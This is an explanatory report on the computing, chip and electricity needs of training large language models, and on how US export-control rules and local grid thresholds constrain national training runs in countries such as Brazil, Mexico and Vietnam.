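# Chip export controls and grid capacity as limits on training large AI models outside the largest economies

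## What a training run needs: computation, chips and electricity

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, the training software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and this repeats across trillions of tokens. Training runs on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100. A large run uses hundreds or thousands of them for weeks, and they draw electricity the whole time.

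The United States requires exporters to get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, before they ship the most advanced accelerators to a number of countries. The local network operator decides how much power a site may draw. Either constraint could stop a country outside the largest economies from training a large model. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) examines whether they would do so in Brazil and Mexico, for a model that would lag behind the best but still serve education, legal work and public administration in the local language.

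The computation, chips and electricity that a training run needs depend heavily on its size. A frontier-scale run is about as large as the runs that produced the most capable models of its time. A national training run, meaning one by or for a country's public bodies or domestic firms outside the United States and China, is usually far smaller. For either kind of run, four short formulas give numbers that a regulator or a grid engineer can check against a limit.

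### From model to operations

The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it. One operation is a FLOP, and the standard estimate is:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). *ScAn-Bench* (2026) breaks the 6 into two parts. Making a prediction takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working back through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error takes about twice as many, adding 4 more.

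The estimate leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. This omission usually matters little. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts it at about 2% of the total. For the Swiss model Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the short formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The developers' own estimate in *Apertus* (2025) is 7% higher, at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP.

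Using the wrong parameter count causes a much bigger error. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and pass each token through only a few of them. The formula should include only the active parameters, which are the ones used to process a given token. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. It was trained on 17 trillion tokens, and *ÜberWeb* (2026) puts its training compute at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give a figure about thirty times too high.

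A hypothetical national model with 30 billion parameters, all of them active, would need 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 6 trillion tokens, slightly less than Trinity Large needed.

### From operations to chips

Chips needed = training FLOP ÷ (seconds × peak speed × utilisation)

Peak speed depends on the number format. In 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second, according to *Mecellem Models* (2026), a report on Turkish models for legal text. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion, but that figure assumes sparsity, a mode that skips certain zeros, and the peak for ordinary training is half that. The H100's peak in 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity is also 1,979 trillion. A planner who assumes 8-bit training instead of 16-bit will therefore estimate half as many chips, but needs to be sure that the training software can deliver the higher speed.

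Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines it as tokens processed per second, times the FLOP each token requires, divided by peak speed. This is stricter than the "GPU utilisation" on a monitoring screen, which can show a chip as fully busy when it is mostly moving data in and out of memory and doing little useful arithmetic.

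At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 396 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the hypothetical run would take about 758,000 chip-hours, or about 527 chips running continuously for 60 days.

Is 40% realistic? Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research group that tracks AI models and hardware, gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises practitioners to aim above 40%. Several recent reports come in well below that:

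- *EngGPT2* (2026), on an Italian model, records an average of about 21% over a 23-day phase on up to 512 chips, and about 8% in a shorter phase afterwards.
- *Mecellem Models* reports about 20% on MareNostrum 5, a public supercomputer in Barcelona.
- *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% in steady running, and 18% once the slow warm-up after each restart counts too.

At 20% of peak speed, the hypothetical run needs about 1,053 chips for the same 60 days. A newer chip can do more work than an older one even at a lower percentage of its peak. The Beam figure of 21% is for Nvidia's B300, which has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second. This gives about 470 trillion operations per second, more than an H100 delivers at 40%.

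*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a real run of almost exactly the same size as the invented one. The model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which took about 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP. Utilisation was about 41% while the software was running, but the main stage took 9.5 days on 512 H100s and then 35 days on 1,024, including crashes. That is about 977,000 chip-hours, for an overall utilisation of about 30%. At that rate the invented run would need roughly 700 chips rather than 527. A project also needs more computing than the formula gives, because the formula covers only one successful run. Post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant, took about nine more days, partly because the team had to repeat its stages to find good settings.

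Countries and companies own different kinds of chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds up the peak 8-bit speed of all the chips at a site and divides by the H100's 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. At 16-bit speeds, which give similar ratios, an A100 (312 trillion operations per second) counts as about a third of an H100, and a B300 as about 2.3 H100s. The unit measures peak capacity, so two sites with equal H100-equivalents can complete quite different amounts of training.

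### From chips to megawatts

Peak load = chips × power per chip, including its share of the server × PUE

The H100 draws up to 700 watts. It sits in a server with processors, memory, network cards and fans, and a standard server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kW, or nearly 1.3 kW per chip. Actual draw is lower. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered one of these servers at Brookhaven National Laboratory while it trained a 13-billion-parameter language model. Its draw peaked at about 8.4 kW, or 1.05 kW per chip, and barely exceeded that in a stress test designed to load every component fully. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, added data from servers working in groups and found that demanding jobs averaged no more than 76% of the rated power.

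The building needs power too, mostly for cooling. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an industry average of 1.52, or 1.36 when larger sites are given more weight. New facilities routinely report 1.3 or lower.

Multiplying 1.05 kW by 1.36 gives about 1.4 kW per H100, including all overheads. The 527 chips in the hypothetical run would then draw about 0.74 MW. For comparison, the largest AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks exceed 1,000 MW.

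An engineer sizing the connection would use a higher figure. Latif and colleagues note that designers usually plan for the manufacturer's rating, because providing too little power is a worse mistake than providing too much. Brookhaven's racks can supply 70 kW to five servers that together draw about 42 kW. Epoch AI adds 14% for network switches and other equipment outside the servers. For sites outside the biggest cloud companies, it assumes a peak PUE of 1.4 to allow for the extra cooling needed on hot days. On those assumptions, each H100 needs about 2 kW of capacity, and the same 527 chips need about 1.07 MW.

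### Power and energy

Energy = peak load × hours

Drawing 0.74 MW for 60 days uses about 1.1 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 1,100 megawatt-hours (MWh). The formula gives an upper limit, because no site draws its peak power for the whole period. The table shows variations of the invented run, all at 1.4 kW per chip.

| Duration and utilisation | H100s | Peak load | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days, 40% | 527 | 0.74 MW | 1.1 GWh |
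| 60 days, 20% | 1,053 | 1.5 MW | 2.1 GWh |
| 120 days, 40% | 263 | 0.37 MW | 1.1 GWh |
| 10 days, 40% | 3,160 | 4.4 MW | 1.1 GWh |

Three of the four rows show the same energy use, but the load varies twelvefold among them. Load, measured in megawatts, is the power drawn at one moment. It is what matters to the grid because a cable or transformer can carry only so much at once. A site that would exceed that limit needs new equipment, however briefly it runs.

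The electricity bill depends on megawatt-hours, which measure the total energy used over time. Electricity for the invented run would cost about $117,000 in Brazil or $93,000 in Mexico, at the industrial tariffs that Malagon and colleagues use ($110 and $88 per MWh). The run's 758,000 chip-hours would cost far more, about $1.5 million at the $2 per H100-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume for their own run. Cheap electricity therefore reduces the total cost of a national run only slightly, but having a spare megawatt available at the right substation can prevent a long delay.

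### Why the chips have to sit together

The hypothetical model is too large to train on one H100. Its parameters take up 60 GB in 16-bit form, most of the chip's 80 GB of memory, and training has to store several more values for every parameter. Engineers therefore split the model across chips. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic of a single layer among several chips, and pipeline parallelism places different layers on different chips. Data parallelism then runs copies of the whole arrangement on different text and combines their corrections to the parameters. Each method requires the chips to exchange results constantly, so a slow link leaves expensive hardware idle.

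The training run for the German model Soofi S used up to 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips in 64 servers, according to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). Fast direct links join the eight chips inside each server, and every chip has its own 400-gigabit-per-second port to the network between servers. Even within one hall, scattering a job at random across a 512-chip cluster can slow it by a factor of two to three through network congestion, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

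The grid must therefore supply the whole load at one site. With ordinary training methods, a country cannot split a 0.74 MW load into about 50 kW at each of fifteen university basements. The load is also uneven. Newkirk and colleagues recorded characteristic swings in power draw during language-model training, which they think may affect grid stability.

### Licence lines, quotas and network lines

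The limits on a training run come in three kinds, and crossing them has very different consequences.

A licence line is a legal threshold above which approval is required. US export rules set theirs mainly by total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed. If a chip is above the line and the destination is on the list, the exporter needs approval from BIS before shipping. The line applies regardless of the number of chips, so a single fast accelerator can need a licence. BIS may approve the shipment, attach conditions, take months to decide or refuse. Other legal thresholds only impose duties. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model has to report on systemic risks. *EngGPT2* notes that its model, at 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, falls well below this threshold. The invented run would use about a ninth of the threshold amount.

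Malagon and colleagues test their scenarios against a quota of 50,000 advanced chips per country, and the invented training run would use about 1% of that. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included national quotas of this sort, but the United States never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026. All buyers in a country share its quota, so even a small project can be unable to get chips if a large cloud company has already used up the quota.

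A grid threshold is the power draw at a particular site above which physical works or extra procedures may be needed. Malagon and colleagues set two for urban sites in Brazil and Mexico. Above 1 MW, the network company may have to reinforce a transformer or run a second supply line, and some jurisdictions also require an environmental assessment. Above 10 MW, a site typically needs its own substation. They think a public institution with few engineers and lawyers could meet these requirements, but slowly. The hypothetical run stays under 1 MW at its expected draw of 0.74 MW, but would exceed it if the engineers plan for rated power or if utilisation drops to 20%. The run would still be allowed in either case, but it might have to wait for a transformer.

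## How large frontier training runs have become

The largest training run on public record is that of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch AI's model database, lists an estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, almost 900 times the size of the invented 30-billion-parameter run. A larger run may well exist, because about half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI counts as notable have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

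### How analysts arrive at the figures

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes how Epoch AI determines the computation used to train a model. If the developer reports a figure, Epoch AI uses it. If the developer has published only the model's design and the amount of training data, Epoch AI calculates the number of operations from these, much as in the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. Otherwise, it estimates the computation from the hardware and training time, the cost, or the model's benchmark scores.

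Epoch AI also grades its confidence in its estimates. It expects the true value to lie, nine times out of ten, within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one, and a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one. Even with the best grade, GPT-6 Astra's training could have used between about 3 × 10^26 and 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimated the energy used to train Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, from the amount of chip time the run took. It put that at 246 million H100-hours, based on known details about the previous model, Grok 3, and xAI's often vague statements about how far it had scaled up. Epoch AI then multiplied this by the chip's 700 watts, by 2.03 for the other hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because average draw is lower than peak, which gave 310 GWh. At rental prices of about $2 per H100-hour, the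 run cost about $490 million. The number of H100-hours is the least certain input, and any error in it changes the energy and cost estimates by the same proportion.

The peak load depends on how many chips ran at once. On the same power assumptions, an H100 needs about 1.7 kW at peak. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus 1 site had 200,000 H100-equivalents from February 2025. If all of them were H100s used to train Grok 4, the run would have taken 51 days at about 340 MW. With half as many chips, it would have taken 102 days at 170 MW.

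Anthropic has disclosed surprisingly low upper limits on the size of some of its training runs. In 2025 the company told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2025). In December 2026 Anthropic's Sam McCandlish stated that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, discusses the statement, and one reply there points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

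A frontier-scale training run at the end of 2026 uses roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. A country that wanted to match the largest known run would need to plan for the top of that range, but some very capable models were trained with compute near or below the bottom of it.

Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In the fourteen months since Grok 4, the record has less than doubled, whereas fivefold annual growth would have multiplied it by more than six. Two rough estimates can't establish a slowdown, especially when estimates for so many recent models are missing, but a slowdown would have a precedent in GPT-5. Earlier GPT releases were each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*,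 and GPT-5 broke that pattern in 2025. Continuing it would have taken 10^27 FLOP for pretraining alone.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving users

In pretraining, which section 1 described, a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to good results. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code during this second stage. Epoch AI's FLOP totals and McCandlish's figure include both stages.

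The second stage can improve a model a great deal without a larger pretraining run. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives the example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored lower on the index, at 137 compared with 149. Anthropic did not test all the models in the same configuration, so small differences in score mean little.

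Serving users, known as inference, takes a very large amount of computing on top of training. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its total capacity over time in units of power. It had about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the last figure into about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference and the other half to research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development computing went to experiments rather than final training runs.

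Training GPT-6 Astra would have needed about 275,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation. The run's length is not public, so the 100 days are an assumption. That many chips would be about a sixth of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion, about twenty times the estimated cost of the whole Grok 4 run.

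### A gigawatt campus is not a gigawatt run

Two AI campuses now have more than a gigawatt of IT power, the power available to the computers themselves. Epoch AI estimates 1,246 MW for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis and 1,037 MW for the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is third with 824 MW. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20–50% to these figures.

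These figures are also inferred. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) explains that analysts often estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. When they know the number and type of chips, they use the servers' power rating instead, which is more reliable. About 80% of the estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

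A campus of this size usually runs many jobs at once. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), Anthropic and the software company Cursor use the site alongside SpaceXAI. SpaceX stated in its stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), that Grok 5 was training there while Anthropic rented capacity at both Colossus sites for $1.25 billion a month.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body for the power industry, studied the power load of individual training runs with Epoch AI in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025). The largest runs then drew 100–150 MW, as Latitude Media reported, and their load had been growing 2.2-fold a year. They are projected to draw 4–16 GW each in 2030, according to Epoch AI.

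The method starts from the growth in training computation. Power demand grows more slowly than computation because chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and longer runs lower it further. If the 2.2-fold growth continued from 2025, demand would reach 5–8 GW in 2030, well inside the projected range. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) instead extrapolates from the size of computing clusters, and projects that the leading cluster in 2030 will need 9 GW of power and have two million chips, with hardware costing $200 billion.

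For 2026, the 2.2-fold trend implies a power draw of 220–330 MW. GPT-6 Astra's FLOP total implies a similar load, since 275,000 H100s at 1.4 kW each would draw about 385 MW. With chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2 and a PUE of 1.4, the load would be about 325 MW. On either estimate, the largest known run would use a fraction of Colossus 2's power capacity.

A 4 GW run would not fit into any campus on Epoch AI's list. The largest planned campus, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2.263 GW of IT power in 2028. The upper end of the projection, 16 GW, is slightly more than the combined IT power of all 99 sites Epoch AI covers. Runs on that scale would need much larger campuses or would have to be split across several sites.

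The projection could also be too high. If training compute grew only as fast as it did between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, and chips kept improving by 40% a year, the load would rise by about a quarter each year, and the largest run in 2030 would draw less than 1 GW. Two data points are too few for a reliable forecast, but the 4–16 GW range depends heavily on the older, faster trend.

Training costs have risen more slowly than training FLOP. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to track the cost of the most expensive run to date, and finds that it has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. The table converts the trends to yearly rates.

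| Measure | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP of frontier language-model runs, since 2020 | about 5× | Epoch AI |
| Peak load of the largest runs, up to 2025 | 2.2× | Epoch AI |
| Cost of the most expensive run, since 2023 | about 2× | Poleg |
| H100-equivalents at the largest site, since August 2024 | about 3.3× | Epoch AI |
| IT power of the largest site, since mid-2024 | about 2.3× | Epoch AI |

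### The legal lines at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Two US state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. California requires developers above it to publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, and places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

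Neither line limits how many chips a developer may buy, and a developer that crosses one needs no export licence on that account.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell which developers have trained a model above a compute threshold. When Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 FLOP, several developers had published too little for a direct estimate, so it inferred their models' training compute from benchmark scores. The thresholds are also only loosely related to capability. According to McCandlish, some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 would fall below the threshold in the state laws.

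### Where the computing power is

About 72% of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. The shares come from Epoch AI's data on chip imports, which trace chips to the country where they end up.

An older Epoch AI count, which Human Progress quotes, put the United States' share at about 75% and China's at 15%. It covered only a dataset of known AI supercomputers, so the two counts do not show that China's share has fallen.

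Much of the AI computing power in a country may also belong to a foreign company and already be rented out. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These companies have data centres in many countries.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, which implies a world total of about 12 to 17 million H100-equivalents. With an 18% share, the countries outside the United States and China would have had 2 to 3 million between them. That is enough for about ten training runs the size of GPT-6 Astra, if all the chips were available and in the right places. The world total has grown since then, and Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it grows about 3.3-fold a year.

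Chip quality affects how much power a data centre needs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power. The site uses Huawei's Ascend chips and needs about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, two and a half times as much as Colossus 2. At the same utilisation, a run the size of GPT-6 Astra would occupy the whole site for about eleven months.

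### The distance from a national run

The table compares frontier-scale runs with runs of 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. All four rows assume H100s at 40% utilisation and 1.4 kW per chip.

| Training run | Duration | H100s | Peak load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 60 days | 490 | 0.68 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 60 days | 4,900 | 6.8 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100 days | 29,000 | 41 MW |
| 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP (GPT-6 Astra) | 100 days | 275,000 | 385 MW |

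GPT-6 Astra's training run is 94 times as large in FLOP as the 10^25 run and 940 times as large as the 10^24 run. It needs only about 56 and 560 times as much power, because it is spread over more days. A frontier-scale run of 10^26 FLOP is 10 and 100 times as large as the same two runs, and needs about 6 and 60 times as much power. Its 41 MW is still four times the load at which an urban site in Brazil or Mexico typically needs its own substation, while the 10^25 run stays below that load.

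## How United States controls decide which chips need a licence

The 527 H100s for the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter run would fill 66 standard servers. A public laboratory in Mexico could import those servers without a US licence, but a laboratory in Vietnam would need one. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Mexico would also need one, and BIS would presume that it should refuse the application.

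These differences come from the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes and enforces. An exporter must determine whether the regulations cover the chip, whether US law applies to it, where it is going, who is buying it and what the buyer will do with it. If the answers mean the export needs a licence, the outcome depends on how BIS reviews the application.

### Total processing performance and performance density

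The regulations give each type of controlled product a classification number. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, and computers or circuit boards containing them come under 4A090. A server with eight H100s is therefore a 4A090 item, but its status depends on the speed of each chip inside it, not on the eight added together. Two measures decide whether a chip is covered:

Total processing performance (TPP) = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers processed

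Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres

Peak speed is measured without sparsity, and a chip that handles several number formats takes its highest score. Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, switching formats usually doesn't change it. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so both give a TPP of about 15,800. The area in the second formula includes only silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors, which in practice means manufacturing processes of about 16 nanometres or newer.

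Since October 2023 the lines have been as follows. A chip needs to meet only one row.

| Classification | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Paragraphs 4A090.a and 4A090.b cover computers that contain chips from the matching paragraph of 3A090. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming cards, are covered only if their TPP is 4,800 or higher.

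Without the density test, a buyer could replace one large controlled chip with several small uncontrolled ones. Nvidia's L4, a card for running models rather than training them, has a TPP of only about 1,900, but it comes under 3A090.a because its performance is high for its chip area.

| Nvidia chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Performance density | Classification |
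|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 2,000 | 2.5 | outside 3A090 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | outside 3A090 |
| L4 | 121 | 1,936 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |

A country cannot avoid the licence requirement by buying older A100s. The A100's TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4% above the threshold, and its density is also just over the density threshold. The hypothetical training run would need about 1,670 A100s, three times the number of H100s.

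The controls do not cover the V100, but it would be a poor way to train this model. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about 4,170 V100s. At 300 watts each, the chips would draw 1.25 MW, not counting servers or cooling. A laboratory that chose them to avoid needing a licence would exceed the 1 MW grid threshold for urban sites in Brazil and Mexico.

The A100 is so close to the line because BIS based the line on it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the October 2022 rule that introduced the chip controls, covered chips with both a score of at least 4,800 and connections to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, which kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. The October 2023 rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the connection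 test and introduced the present .a and .b paragraphs. Nvidia then produced the H20, whose TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 line. BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing directly to a company, as it did for H20 shipments to China in April 2025.

### Chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its accelerators in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and a finished server may never enter US territory. US law still covers the server through the foreign direct product rule.

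That rule, as amended by BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, makes a foreign-made item subject to US regulations if it meets both a product test and a destination test. An item meets the product test if it is of a controlled type and its maker used either certain US technology or software directly, or a factory whose essential equipment came from such technology. TSMC's advanced factories depend on American equipment, so leading AI chips meet the product test whoever designs them.

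The destination test once covered only certain countries and buyers. The AI Diffusion Rule extended it to the whole world, and this is one of the few parts of that rule to survive its repeal in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A TSMC-made chip therefore remains subject to US regulations wherever it goes, but whether a particular shipment needs a licence depends on the destination and the buyer. The Vietnamese laboratory would not avoid these regulations by ordering from a Taiwanese server maker or a reseller in Europe.

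### Which destinations need a licence

Covered chips need a licence if they are going to a country in any of three BIS country groups. Group D:1 lists countries of national security concern, D:4 countries of concern over missile technology, and D:5 countries under a US arms embargo. BIS drew up D:4 for missile controls, but because of it, AI chips going to most Gulf countries now need a licence. The table uses the August 2026 version of BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* and puts each country in the most restrictive of the three groups that applies to it.

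| Group | Mid-sized economies in it |
|---|---|
| D:1 (national security) | Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Azerbaijan |
| D:4 (missile technology) | Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Oman, Bahrain, Egypt, Jordan, Pakistan |
| D:5 (arms embargo) | Russia, Iran, Iraq, Venezuela |

Israel is also in D:4, but the October 2023 rule exempted countries in either of two friendlier groups, A:5 and A:6, and Israel is in A:6. India, Mexico, Argentina, South Africa, Türkiye and Poland are in none of the three restricted groups. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are also outside those groups, but the November 2026 rule added a separate licence requirement for them.

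The October 2022 controls applied to China, and BIS extended them to Macau in early 2023. The October 2023 rule added the remaining countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule replaced this list with a licence requirement for every country, but in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirement. The law firm Covington (2026) explained that BIS kept enforcing the requirement for the three groups, so exporters spent eighteen months working from rules that did not match the published text. The November 2026 rule restored the three groups to the published text.

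Countries can move between groups. The United Arab Emirates left D:4 in July 2026, though Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that only approved entities there have easier access to AI chips. For D:5, the State Department's embargo list takes precedence over BIS's table. The D:5 restrictions on Cambodia therefore ended as soon as the State Department lifted its embargo in November 2025, although BIS didn't update its table until the following February, in its *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026). Cambodia is still in D:1, so exports of advanced chips there still need licences.

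Vietnam may be the next country removed from D:1. In February 2026 President Trump told the Vietnamese leader Tô Lâm that he would direct agencies to consider removing it, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Vietnam Eyes Strategic Tech Leap* (2026). Vietnam was still in Group D in August. Its removal would end the destination requirement for the laboratory's 66 servers, unless BIS imposed a separate requirement on Vietnam like Brazil's.

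### The buyer's parent company and the intended use

A shipment to Mexico can still need a licence because of who owns the buyer. Covered chips need a licence anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the example of an order from a customer in Singapore with a Chinese parent, which BIS would still refuse.

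This test has applied since November 2023, but its status became unclear after May 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement from one section of the regulations to another, and Holland & Knight (2026) report that once BIS stopped enforcing that rule, companies asked whether the requirement still applied. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that it did, for chips and computers in both the .a and .b paragraphs. The guidance created no new obligation, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* points out, but it removed a possible excuse for selling to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries without a licence.

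BIS also keeps an Entity List of named organisations that need licences for US goods. In September 2025 it expanded these restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended the expansion. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension to 10 January 2027.

A shipment that passes all these tests may still need a licence because of its purpose. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* describes a May 2025 policy under which supplying chips to train an AI model can require a licence if the supplier knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of such use, so an exporter cannot ignore warning signs and claim ignorance. A model for schools and government offices would not normally raise this problem,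 but the exporter would want to know who else will use the machines.

### How BIS reviews an application

The standard BIS uses to review a licence application varies, and it can matter more to the buyer than the need for a licence. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant gives it strong reasons to grant it. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless there are strong reasons to refuse. In case-by-case review, BIS starts with no presumption either way.

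Most applications for D:5 countries and Macau, or for companies with a parent there, face a presumption of denial. For other buyers in D:1 and D:4, the October 2023 rule set a presumption of approval. Under these presumptions, the Vietnamese laboratory would probably receive its chips after a wait, while the Chinese subsidiary in Mexico would probably be refused.

China itself now has an exception. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, moved some chips for buyers in China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The numbers fit two products that BIS names:

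- Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second.
- AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1% under the line, and a bandwidth of 6,000.

Nvidia's B300 is well above both lines. Its 16-bit speed alone gives it a TPP of 36,000.

The exporter must meet many conditions. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. Total exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to US customers, measured by aggregate TPP. An independent American laboratory must test, on US soil, a sample from every shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

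The day before the rule took effect, President Trump signed a 25% tariff which, according to Baker McKenzie, applies to chips of this class that enter the United States on their way to customers elsewhere. A Taiwanese-made H200 bound for China has to enter the United States to meet the testing condition, so it would presumably incur the tariff. The tariff puts into effect Trump's December 2025 announcement that China could buy such chips if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

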